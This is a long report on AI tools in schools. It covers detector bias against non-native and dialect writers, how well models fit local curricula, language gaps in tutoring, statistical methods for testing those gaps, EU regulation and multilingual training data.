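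In 2023, the researchers explained that many detectors look for text that a language model can easily predict. Learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices more like a native speaker's.

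Those detectors are now out of date, and the result does not hold everywhere. Al Ali and colleagues found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were harder to predict than those by native speakers, probably because Czech has many word endings to get wrong. They tested three kinds of detector and found no systematic bias against non-native writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector, found a significant difference only for texts under 300 words.

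The problem persists in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 test in which 16 detectors flagged learners' essays more often. Results vary widely by detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of them and another flagged all. Professional editing by native speakers lowered one detector's false alarm rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 19.9% to 27.3%. One of the researchers works for the company that edited the manuscripts.

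Dialect may raise the risk too. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) compared four open detectors on short, informal texts. Three had clearly lower recall for African American English than for standard American English: 0.20 against 0.35 for Desklib, 0.52 against 0.72 for Radar and 0.71 against 0.97 for E5-small. Basu and colleagues interpret low recall as a risk of mistaking human writing for AI, but they describe the calculation inconsistently, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Because error rates vary this much, a detector's result alone is poor grounds for accusing a pupil of cheating.

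### Should a tool correct dialect?

Comparing a tool with human graders doesn't show whether it grades fairly when the graders disagree about what counts as a mistake. If a pupil who speaks African American English writes "She always studying," one teacher may correct it and another may accept it as a regular feature of the pupil's dialect.

The case for correcting dialect in pupils' writing is that exams and employers usually expect the standard variety. The Estonian exam, for example, awards a third of its points for spelling, punctuation and formatting, and lowers the vocabulary score for language too far from the written standard. If a tool doesn't point out these differences, pupils may lose marks later without knowing why. Pupils who speak the standard variety at home learn many of its rules without being taught, so the others are at a disadvantage if school doesn't teach them. The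 American educator Lisa Delpit similarly argued in her 1988 essay *The Silenced Dialogue* that teachers should respect pupils' home language but also teach the rules of the dominant culture explicitly.

The case against correcting the sentence is that it follows the rules of the pupil's dialect, so it isn't an error. Correcting it also implies that the pupil's family speaks badly, which may make the pupil less willing to write. In 1974, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an American association of writing teachers, adopted a resolution affirming students' right to their own varieties of language. Corrections can also take the place of more useful advice, as they did in the feedback that Tan and colleagues collected for English learners.

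Part of the dispute is about the wording and timing of feedback, which a developer can change. A tool could present "She is always studying" as the standard written English form, instead of labelling the pupil's version wrong. It could suggest the standard form only when the task requires it, and leave dialect alone in a science answer or a story's dialogue. It could also score ideas and standard English separately, so that a dialect form does not lower the mark for the argument.

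The harder disagreement is over whether schools should require the standard variety at all. Supporters point out that pupils will be at a disadvantage if schools drop the requirement while employers keep it. Opponents reply that employers will keep penalising dialect for as long as schools teach that it is incorrect. Better grading software can't resolve this disagreement. Language models tend to favour standard English, so a developer who gives no instruction on dialect will probably end up with a tool that corrects it.

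A tool also has to work out why a pupil wrote a sentence a certain way. An English learner might write "She always studying" because they have not yet learned how English uses "is", and would need the rule explained. A speaker of African American English already has a rule for leaving "is" out, and needs to know when standard English differs. A teacher who knows both pupils can tell which explanation each one needs, but a tool can't work this out from the sentence alone.

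## Does the content fit the curriculum and the country?

The best models seem to cover most of the subject matter in national exams and textbooks. They are less reliable at keeping to a particular syllabus and choosing examples that suit the country, and schools in rich English-speaking countries have the same problem.

### The parts of curriculum alignment

Teachers can check each part of curriculum alignment separately, starting with the most basic, whether the topic is in the syllabus. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, along with four administrators and a student. One computer science teacher had used AI to write a twelve-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook.

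An AI tool can cover the right topic at the wrong level. A physics teacher in the same study warned that ChatGPT is "not an O-level teacher" and may explain a topic in far more depth than the syllabus requires.

Many schools also prescribe methods and terms. If pupils have to practise long division, a tool that reaches the right answer another way doesn't help them, and a test that checks only final answers would miss the problem. Suchdev and Lovato (2026), in *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, asked three models from mid-2025 to adapt American mathematics problems for other countries. The models always kept the American term "third-graders", although Indian schools call the year Standard 3 and Pakistani schools call it Class 3.

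The order of teaching matters because a lesson can depend on something the class hasn't learned yet. *Shiksha Copilot* (2025) examined AI-generated lesson plans in the Indian state of Karnataka. A mathematics teacher said the "beginner-level" materials required number skills that the pupils were still acquiring. The order is strictest in early reading, where beginners practise on decodable text, which uses only the letter-sounds they have already learned. One word with an untaught letter-sound can make an otherwise correct page unsuitable.

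Finally, examples and units should suit the country. Suchdev and Lovato told the models to write for Bengali-speaking pupils in India, but 77 of the 101 currency references in the output were to the Bangladeshi taka. In Hindi, the models always used Indian rupees.

A single country may have several sets of curriculum rules. *CHSR-RRF* (2026) reports that three authorities govern what secondary schools in Cameroon teach, depending on the stage. A passage can therefore be useful and accurate but outside a particular pupil's syllabus.

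### Textbook questions from Nepal

In *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors*, Acharya, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested several of these parts together. They gave four models from 2024 and 2025 science and mathematics questions for grades 5 to 10 from Nepal's approved textbooks. People who knew the curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven criteria. To pass on local relevance, an answer had to use examples familiar in Nepal, such as buying momos (dumplings) in Kathmandu.

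| Criterion | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-235B | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the question | 97.7% | 99.7% | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Correct facts | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 96.1% |
| Clear for the grade | 90.9% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 77.5% |
| Locally relevant | 97.8% | 95.0% | 90.3% | 80.1% |
| Engaging | 99.1% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| No harmful content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct solution | 98.1% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 95.1% |
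| Overall | 97.6% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 90.8% |

The overall score is a simple average of the seven criteria, so it doesn't show how many answers passed all of them. If the graders applied every criterion to every answer, between 9% and 17% of GPT-4o's answers failed at least one. The lower figure is the share of answers that were unclear, and the upper figure is the sum of its failure rates on all seven criteria. For Kimi K2, the same calculation gives 22% to 64%.

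Kimi K2's local relevance was lowest in grade 5 mathematics, at 61.29%. Acharya and colleagues do not give the number of questions, but this figure equals 19 out of 31. If it is based on 31 answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 76%. They describe the failures as alienating or confusing, but answers with generic examples also failed, and these need not confuse anyone. However, some of their sample questions already mention Nepal's Terai region or a loan in Nepalese rupees, which makes it easier to give a local answer than an ordinary pupil's question would.

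The paper also doesn't give the number of graders. It says that pass-or-fail criteria ensure high agreement, but doesn't report how often the graders agreed. By comparison, Suchdev and Lovato had a second person independently label 966 of the models' changes, and the two sets of labels matched 91% of the time. Without such a check, a difference of a few points in clarity or engagement could come from the graders.

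Acharya and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models are not ready to teach in Nepal without a teacher's supervision. Their results are a good reason to have teachers check Kimi K2's answers. For the other three models, the conclusion depends on how many unclear explanations a school will accept, and the researchers set no limit. About one in ten of GPT-4o's explanations was unclear. The researchers did not grade teachers' or textbooks' explanations by the same criteria, or measure what pupils learned, so the study can't show whether that rate is worse than what pupils get now.

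The test was in English, so the failures cannot be due to a poor command of Nepali. But the study has no comparison country, so it cannot show that the models serve Nepal worse than anywhere else. The most common failure of the three stronger models was a lack of clarity, which could be just as common in answers for American pupils. Local relevance is the only criterion specific to Nepal, and GPT-4o met it almost 98% of the time.

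Acharya and colleagues also argue that models do worse with younger pupils. The average score in mathematics was 89.9% in grade 5 and 96.5% in grade 9. Science scores show no such trend, as the highest average was in grade 6 (99.0%) and the lowest in grade 7 (95.0%).

### Curriculum documents and lesson plans elsewhere

Test results suggest that poor curriculum fit affects richer countries as well as places like Nepal, although the tests differ too much to compare the size of the problem. IT Brief Australia reported on a test of seven mainstream models against four curricula from Australia and New Zealand. Most scored below 17% on recalling curriculum content, and two scored 0% when asked to interpret specific entries in the lists of what pupils should learn. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, reached 80% on open-ended questions about concepts. A model may therefore answer questions about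 a topic well without being able to recall what a particular curriculum requires pupils to learn about it.

All four curricula were also under revision, and IT Brief New Zealand reports that models often answered with outdated information. Supplying the current curriculum to the model can help. In *COGENT* (2025), a method based on this idea raised average alignment scores from 4.08 to 4.62.

Older models often failed to match American standards too. *Evaluating Instructional Alignment in LLM-Generated Math Tasks Using Expert Teacher Annotations* used 300 elementary mathematics problems and the Common Core standards, which many US states share, and reports alignment of 53.7% for GPT-4, 34.3% for Mixtral and 18.4% for Llama 2. *Large Language Models in K-12 Education* (Korver, Lazovich and Reda, 2026) examined history, where standards differ by state. According to PulseAugur's *LLMs struggle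 to align with state history curricula, study finds*, the models adapted well to the pupil's grade but adjusted the history to a state's perceived politics rather than its curriculum.

Research on lesson plans has reached similar conclusions. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reviews studies that compared plans with official standards, including those of Turkey and New Jersey, and finds that the plans were coherent but often aligned poorly with the standards. In the New Jersey comparison, 18 plans by ChatGPT and Gemini had narrower objectives than the state's standards.

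Teachers in Ghana were more positive. Staff of the national curriculum council built AI apps for individual subjects, and 71 teachers tried them in 2025. According to Ghana News Agency's *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education* (2025), 99% found no errors in the content. But teachers may overlook errors, and an error-free lesson plan can still be at the wrong level or out of sequence.

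Models may find the order of teaching harder than the topics themselves. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026), which used simulated pupils, attributes the main failure of tutors that rely on a language model alone to managing the sequence of topics, the conversation and assessment all at once, not to a lack of subject knowledge. In China, Liang and colleagues used official textbooks to map school concepts and their prerequisites (*Curriculum Brain*, 2026). They also wrote 23,640 test questions, which current models struggled with, according to PulseAugur's *New K-12 knowledge graph benchmarks LLM curriculum cognition*.

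### Do models know the local facts?

*BLUEX v2* (2026) gave 21 models open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. The models did better on questions that require knowledge of Brazil, averaging 8.30 out of 10, than in mathematics, where they averaged 7.29. The questions about Brazil may simply have been easier, but a serious lack of local knowledge would probably have produced a lower score. Exam questions like these test facts, so they don't show whether a model chooses examples that suit the country.

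Brazil has far more text online than most African countries. MBZUAI's *Why models can't answer if the question is about Africa* (2026) describes a test covering 16 African languages, with about 8,000 questions on culturally specific images, such as a Ugandan snack brand and monuments in Kenya. Most models failed. Few of these facts are likely to be in a syllabus, but a tool that lacks them will be worse at producing good local examples.

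When children learn to read, the curriculum includes facts about the language. Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) based the questions in *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* on Kenyan and British teaching materials. One asks how many consonant sounds "dh" stands for in the Kiswahili word *fedha* (one), and another asks for the Kiswahili term for the negated form of a verb (*ukanusho*). All the questions are in English, so misreading Kiswahili instructions can't cause a model to fail.

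The strongest models scored above 90% on both sets, but cheaper ones did much worse on Kiswahili:

| Model | Questions about English | Questions about Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Flash (best low-cost model) | 96.4% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 73.0% | 40.7% |
| Average of models for phones and tablets | 47% | 24% |

The two sets contain different questions, so these differences do not compare results on matched items. Lelièvre and colleagues also removed every question that all ten models in a trial panel answered correctly. This cut 217 of the 377 draft questions about English but only 85 of the 307 about Kiswahili, so the differences would probably have been larger on the full sets. A small model that gets the letter-sounds of Kiswahili wrong is unlikely to write good decodable text in it, although the test did not include that task.

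### Does a local setting make mathematics harder for models?

Another kind of experiment changes only the names, foods and settings in mathematics problems. In *Lost in Cultural Translation*, Karim, Karim and colleagues (2025) rewrote 1,198 problems from GSM8K, an American collection of school mathematics problems, for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. The problems stayed in English. Each of 14 models, most of them from 2024, answered every question three times and got credit for a question only if all three answers were right.

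The drops ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Haitian version to 5.9 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Most of Claude's differences were too small to rule out chance. The scoring rule may also have enlarged the drops. If a model answers correctly with probability *p* and the three attempts are independent, then

strict accuracy = *p*³

A fall in *p* from 95% to 94% would lower strict accuracy from 85.7% to 83.1%. The true effect is smaller because repeated attempts at the same question are not fully independent.

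Unfamiliar culture may not have caused the drops. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably seen the original problems in training, so any change of wording could lower the scores. They did not include a version with different American names, which would have tested this. Some replacements also made the problems odd. In one, 64 chocolate bars became "64 Sai bhaji", a spinach dish that people don't count in pieces.

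Of the 18,887 wrong answers analysed, only 8.5% involved a misunderstanding of currency, units or family relationships. Most of the others were ordinary mistakes in reasoning or calculation. These figures include errors on the original American problems, so they don't show which mistakes the new settings caused.

Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, ran a similar test on six open models, using versions for India, China, Japan, Korea and Africa. Llama 3.1 8B scored an average of 13 points lower on the African version than on the American one, and 8.7 points lower on the Japanese version. Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the African, Chinese and Japanese versions than on the American one, although Tomar and colleagues describe the drop as consistent across models.

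In one of their examples, Jim watches television for two hours and reads for one, three times a week, and the question is how many hours he spends on both in four weeks. Mixtral 8x7B correctly answered 36. When the name was changed to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken, it left out "three times a week" and answered 8 or 12. The mistake has nothing to do with Indian, African or East Asian culture. A weak model may be so unreliable that even a new name can change its answer.

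Stronger models have less room for such a drop. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved every one of a selection of PISA word problems, which 15-year-olds had solved 41% of the time on average. Models still often failed on problems that made no sense, because they calculated an answer instead of identifying the flaw.

### Choosing local examples

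A tool that writes its own problems also has to choose their setting. The World Bank's *The future is Africa* warns of a lesson plan for rural Tanzania that is about pizza instead of chapati. A model can also replace the foreign example and still get the setting wrong. Suchdev and Lovato asked Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to translate 60 problems into seven languages of India, Pakistan and Italy and adapt them to the country. In Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg search competition on Eid, which has no such tradition. One Bengali version for India replaced a Western song with the national anthem of Bangladesh.

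These failures would not lower a mathematics score, because the problems are still mathematically sound. A teacher could spot the taka or the egg hunt in a single problem, but some faults, such as the models' repeated use of the same few names, become visible only across many problems. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with entropy, which is log₂ *n* bits for *n* equally common names. Entropy for names fell by an average of 2.64 bits, equivalent to cutting the number of equally common names to about a sixth.

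Even a well-chosen local example won't suit every class. In the Karnataka study, teachers liked examples from their own state, but some said that places elsewhere in the state meant little to their pupils. Others wanted references to the pupils' own neighbourhood, and a few thought the lesson plans needed more about the rest of India and the world. Teachers could edit the plans in the tool, but they more often adapted them in their heads.

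## How can a school or developer test a tool for these gaps?

A school or developer can measure the gap between two languages by asking the tool the same questions in both and counting how often it gets only one version right. For example, a school in Telangana might want to check a mathematics tutor that its pupils use in English and Telugu.

### Learners, tasks and items

The school should start by writing down who will use the tool and for what. "Telugu speakers" is too vague, because pupils may type in Telugu script, Latin letters or a mixture. Each common way of typing needs its own version of the test questions. Each task also needs its own test, because a tool can do well at one task and badly at another, as Gupta and colleagues found for Czech.

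The school then needs matched items, which are the same questions in English and Telugu. It could translate English questions into Telugu, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a guide from an association of AI developers, warns that translated tests can sound unnatural and change in meaning. The guide is about security risks, but much of its advice applies to any multilingual test. Local teachers could instead write the questions in Telugu, using the textbook's own terms. These questions are closer to what pupils ask, but someone then has to translate them into English to make a pair.

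A good compromise is to write half the items in each language and translate each half into the other language. If the tool does worse in Telugu on both halves, poor translation into Telugu can't be the whole explanation. Machine translation worked well for the PISA questions and can supply a first draft, but a native speaker should check every item. A local teacher should also check the level and terms, because a fluent speaker from elsewhere might miss problems with either.

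Checking a machine-translated test may take less time than a school or developer expects. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) had a model translate 248 word problems for *MGSM-Pro*, a test of mathematical reasoning, and native speakers review the results. The review took almost 12 hours per language, or about three minutes per problem, so 400 similar problems would take about 19 hours. The reviewers also supplied local names, such as "Zainabu" where an older Swahili version had "Carla".

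### Multiple choice or open teaching tasks

A program can mark multiple-choice questions instantly, but lucky guesses make a gap look smaller. Problems with a numerical answer are almost as easy to mark and leave little room for guessing. Neither format shows whether the tool can find a pupil's mistake or hold back the solution. A test of an AI tutor therefore also needs open tasks, such as replying to the pupil who gave 4 as the lowest common multiple of 8 and 4.

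Open replies need a marking scheme. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, the Oxford University Press test of language teaching, used a list of pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things that a good reply would avoid. The score is

score = sum of points for all criteria the reply meets / sum of all positive points

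The school might give a reply 8 points for recognising that the pupil confused factors with multiples and 4 for suggesting a next step, and deduct 6 for stating the answer. A reply that does all three would score 6 out of 12 (8 + 4 − 6), or 50%.

Edgell and colleagues preferred pass-or-fail grading to a rating scale because it makes human and model graders easier to calibrate. They also asked 221 practitioners in 45 countries to rate the test. The tasks averaged 4.42 out of 5 for authenticity, and the criteria averaged 4.18 for adequacy. A school could run a smaller check by asking a few teachers what the grading criteria leave out.

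### Running the tool

A school should test the product that pupils use, with all its instructions, filters and length limits, because any of these can create a gap that the underlying model doesn't have. A developer should also test the model alone. The Frontier Model Forum points out that testing the two separately helps developers locate the failure and choose the right fix.

Each item needs a fresh conversation, so that the English version can't help with the Telugu one. Testing both languages in the same week, in random order, reduces the risk that the tool is updated between them. The school should record the date, the settings and, if the tool displays it, the model version.

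Refusals and blank replies should count as failures, unlike in Anthropic's published scores, because they don't help the pupil.

### Human or model graders

Graders should not know which tool wrote a reply or which version of the question it answers. They will see the reply's language, but the school can shuffle the replies so that those to the two versions of a question don't appear together. One bilingual teacher should grade both languages, since two teachers who each grade one may differ in strictness. In a dialect test, the replies are usually in the standard variety, so graders who see only a neutral version of the question won't know which variety the pupil used.

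A language model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but it may grade less accurately in one of the languages. Suppose a tool's replies are good 80% of the time in both English and Telugu. The grader fails every bad reply, but it passes 95% of the good ones in English and only 85% in Telugu. The tool will then score 76% in English and 68% in Telugu, an 8-point gap caused entirely by the grader.

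In the joint test by government AI institutes, model graders disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The test covered safeguards rather than teaching. The Forum advises validating a model grader separately in each language. The school can do this by having teachers grade a random sample of replies in both languages and checking whether the model is stricter than the teachers in one language.

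### Comparing in pairs

Suppose the school tests 400 matched items with the following results:

| | Right in Telugu | Wrong in Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 310 | 30 |
| Wrong in English | 14 | 46 |

The tool got 340 items right in English (85%) and 324 in Telugu (81%). The 356 items with the same result in both languages don't affect the gap. If *a* is the number right only in English, *b* the number right only in Telugu and *n* the number of items, then

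gap = (a − b) / n = (30 − 14) / 400 = 4 points

standard error = √(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n = √43.36 / 400 = 1.65 points

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.8 to 7.2 points. The school needs to count both kinds of disagreement, because counting only the 30 losses would make ordinary inconsistency look like a gap, as some of the dialect figures did.

McNemar's test asks whether the two kinds of disagreement are too uneven to be chance. If the tool were equally good in both languages, each of the 44 items would be as likely to fall on one side as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is

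(a − b)² / (a + b) = 16² / 44 = 5.8

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.02. If there were no real gap, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

Pairing the questions across languages makes the test much more sensitive. If the school had used different questions of similar difficulty in each language, the same two scores would give an interval from about −1.2 to 9.2 points, which includes zero.

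Fifty items could not settle the question. At the same rates, about four would be right only in English and two only in Telugu. The gap would still be 4 points, but the interval would run from about −5.5 to 13.5. With six disagreements, even a split of five to one would not be unusual by chance (*p* = 0.22), and only a split of six to none would give a *p*-value below the usual limit of 0.05. A result of four to two therefore doesn't show that the tool is fair. The school would need about 540 items for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap like the one in the example.

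A small test can reveal a severe failure. Fifty conversations in each language would be enough to show a difference as large as the one Gupta and colleagues found between GPT-4o's tutoring in English and in Telugu.

A school should decide beforehand how big a gap would change its decision. If the limit is 5 points, the example shows that a gap probably exists but not whether it exceeds the limit. Testing many languages also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 40%.

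An essay grader gives marks instead of right or wrong answers, so the school would average the difference in marks across pairs. Suppose the school tests 100 answers, each in a standard and a dialect version with the same content, and the differences average 0.2 marks with a standard deviation of 0.8. The 95% interval is 0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.8/√100, or about 0.04 to 0.36 marks.

### Repeating the test after updates

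A developer can replace the model behind a tool without changing anything pupils see, so the school should repeat the test after every update it knows of, and at regular intervals in case it misses one. An update can improve accuracy in every language and still widen the gap. If accuracy rose from 85% to 92% in English but only from 81% to 83% in Telugu, the gap would grow from 4 to 9 percentage points. McNemar's test also works for comparing the old and new versions in one language.

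A drawback of reusing the same questions is that they may end up in a later model's training data. Training on an English question may also help a model answer a new translation of it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some questions private and replacing questions regularly.

A tester can also change the details of a problem but keep its structure. Xu and colleagues turned the 248 problems into templates in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Swahili, Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They produced five versions of each problem with new names, new numbers or both, and sometimes an added sentence irrelevant to the answer. They ran 18 models with reasoning turned off or set as low as possible.

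Changing only the names made little difference to accuracy, but changing the numbers often lowered it sharply. The table compares the original problems with versions that have new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. The last two columns give the English score minus the Yoruba score.

| Model | English, original | English, changed | Yoruba, original | Yoruba, changed | Gap, original | Gap, changed |
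|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 98.0% | 93.2% | 86.3% | 80.9% | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.8% | 81.0% | 83.9% | 68.1% | 12.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 88.0% | 74.6% | 68.9% | 22.2 | 19.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 66.0% | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 96.4% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 61.3% | 20.2 | 30.8 |

Scores on the original problems overstated the ability of all five models in both languages. They showed the language gap fairly well for the two Gemini models, but understated it by more than 10 points for GPT-OSS 120B. A developer who chose that model for its steady results in English would find its results less steady in Yoruba.

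Xu and colleagues conclude that models cope better with such changes in well-resourced languages. That holds for Chinese compared with Igbo, Yoruba or Twi, but not for English compared with Swahili or Amharic. Across the five commercial models in their main results, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points in English, 8.2 in Swahili and 8.8 in Amharic.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify the mistakes that two models made on problems with new numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic errors in 10% to 16% of problems in every language, including English. Its rate of language misunderstandings rose from 0.8% in English to 39.2% in Twi, and DeepSeek V3's rose from 1.2% to 62.0%. New numbers can therefore expose weak arithmetic in any language, but most of the gap between languages comes from misreading the problem.

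Testing models on only one version of each problem also gave unreliable rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third of the 18 models on the original problems but seventh when Xu and colleagues averaged scores across five versions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant sentence. They recommend using at least five versions, and found that using ten changed the ranking little.

Five versions of 80 problems give less information than 400 separate problems, because a tool that misreads one version will probably misread the others. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, so using it on all 400 would make a gap look more certain than it is. The school should average the results across the versions of each problem, then calculate the interval from the 80 averages. The same applies when the school asks the tool the same question several times.

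### Does the tool know when it may be wrong?

A tutor that gets more answers wrong in Telugu would do less harm if it identified the doubtful ones and sent the pupil to a teacher. This requires a confidence score that separates right answers from wrong ones in both languages. Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

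*Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) compared English with 16 African languages. Its main results come from seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, answering AfriMMLU, a set of 500 professionally translated MMLU questions. Each model's confidence score was the probability it gave its chosen option. The AUROC of that score was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

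Much of this comparison depends on how hard the questions are. Confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones poorly on hard questions in any language, and on the hardest tenth of the English questions the AUROC was only 0.54. When Grimbly narrowed the English set to its hardest questions, so that accuracy matched that in African languages, the gap almost disappeared. But when the comparison matched questions by their difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method.

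Neither result shows that the confidence score itself is worse in African languages, because a question that is easy in English may be hard for the model in Twi. Accuracy was lower in the African languages at almost every level of difficulty in English. Grimbly recommends publishing both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for difficulty.

Grimbly calculated the share of questions a model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its English error rate. In the African languages, the average was 7.6% (95% interval 5.1% to 10.4%). Whatever the cause of the gap, a tutor held to this standard in those languages would pass more than nine in ten questions to a teacher on average.

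Low accuracy accounts for about half of the shortfall. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right in English and 40% in Yoruba. Even if it could identify every wrong answer in Yoruba, it could answer at most 50 of 100 questions, 40 correctly and 10 incorrectly, without exceeding the English error rate of 20%. The actual limit with perfect confidence scores was 50.8%, and the rest of the drop to 7.6% comes from confidence scores that rank answers badly.

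Developers often recalibrate confidence scores so that, for example, 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. This reduced the average calibration error in African languages from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it did not let the models answer more questions safely, because recalibration doesn't change which answers rank as more confident. Asking the models to state their confidence in words worked even worse, with an AUROC of 0.71 in English and 0.54 in African languages. The latter is close to chance, so a pupil working in one of those languages would learn almost nothing from a model saying it was 90% sure.

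These figures come from small open models answering multiple-choice questions, so they don't apply to the best commercial models of late 2026. But they do show why a school should test a tool's warnings separately in each language, measuring how often the tool answers without a warning and how many of those answers are wrong. A developer should set each language's confidence threshold on one set of items and check it on another.

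### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

The European Union's AI Act classes educational AI systems as high-risk if their purpose is to decide admissions, evaluate learning outcomes, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. Providers of high-risk systems must have ways to detect, prevent and correct bias that is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act does not set a maximum performance gap between languages.

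The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify a grading tool as high-risk if its marks count towards a final result. Under the draft, a tutor that only gives feedback is not high-risk, but it becomes so if it also writes reports that teachers use to decide grades. A reading or pronunciation tool is not high-risk when only the learner uses its feedback, but a tool that places pupils in beginner or advanced classes is.

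Under this reading, the high-risk rules would cover a grader that marks Japanese speakers' exam essays too low, but not a homework tutor that gives away the answer more often in Telugu, even if pupils used it every day.

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for educational uses. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

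Checking a tool for bias with real pupils' work may require sensitive data, such as the pupils' ethnic origin. The amended Act allows providers and deployers to process such data for this purpose, but only exceptionally, when strictly necessary and under safeguards. A test with matched items largely avoids the need for such data, because it uses no information about real pupils.

AI companies have also made a voluntary pledge. India's IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at a summit in India on 19 February 2026, according to ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). The newspaper Greater Kashmir reported that the participants include international companies and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket.

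Companies have pledged to work with governments on test data and expertise for under-represented languages and cultures, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* calls the pledge a major step but notes that it is not binding. A school buying a tool can ask the developer for test results in its pupils' languages, but it can't assume they exist.

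## Does training on more languages close the gap?

If a tool works less well in Telugu than in English, the developer of its underlying model can train the model on more Telugu. Controlled experiments, which change only one thing about the training, show large gains for the languages that developers add and almost none for those they leave out. These experiments measure test accuracy or how well a model predicts text, not how well it teaches.

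### Setting the mixture

Before pretraining, the developer decides how much of each language to include. Copying the proportions of the web would leave some languages with almost nothing, so developers often flatten them. A common method samples language *i* with probability

p_i = n_i^α / (sum of n_j^α over all languages)

where n_i is the amount of text in language *i* and α is a number from 0 to 1. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of English and 1 unit of Telugu, and trains on 1,001 units in total.

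| α | Share of Telugu | Times the model sees each Telugu text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.6 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 0.3 | 11.2% | 112 |
| 0 | 50% | 500 |

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) trained a model on 100 languages and tested several values of the sampling exponent, which controls how strongly the amount of text available in a language affects how often it is sampled in training. Higher values favoured English and French, lower values favoured Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall result.

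The drawback of a low α is repetition. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and used them to fit formulas for multilingual training. One formula estimates how much new text a repeated text is worth:

effective text = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(r − 1))) / λ]

Here U is the amount of different text, r is the number of times the model trains on it, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. If λ were 0.1, training on the Telugu text five times would be worth 4.3U of new text, but training on it 112 times would be worth only 11U.

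Other experiments have found that too much repetition does harm, whereas in this formula it only stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) used German as a stand-in for a low-resource language and measured loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. With heavy repetition, loss first fell and then rose sharply, because the model had begun to memorise the text. The best number of repeats was as high as 15 to 20, while an older rule of thumb for training on a single source was fewer than four. By that standard, an α of 0.6 would suit the Telugu example and 0.3 would be far too low. Larger models deteriorate after fewer repeats, according to earlier research that *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) summarises.

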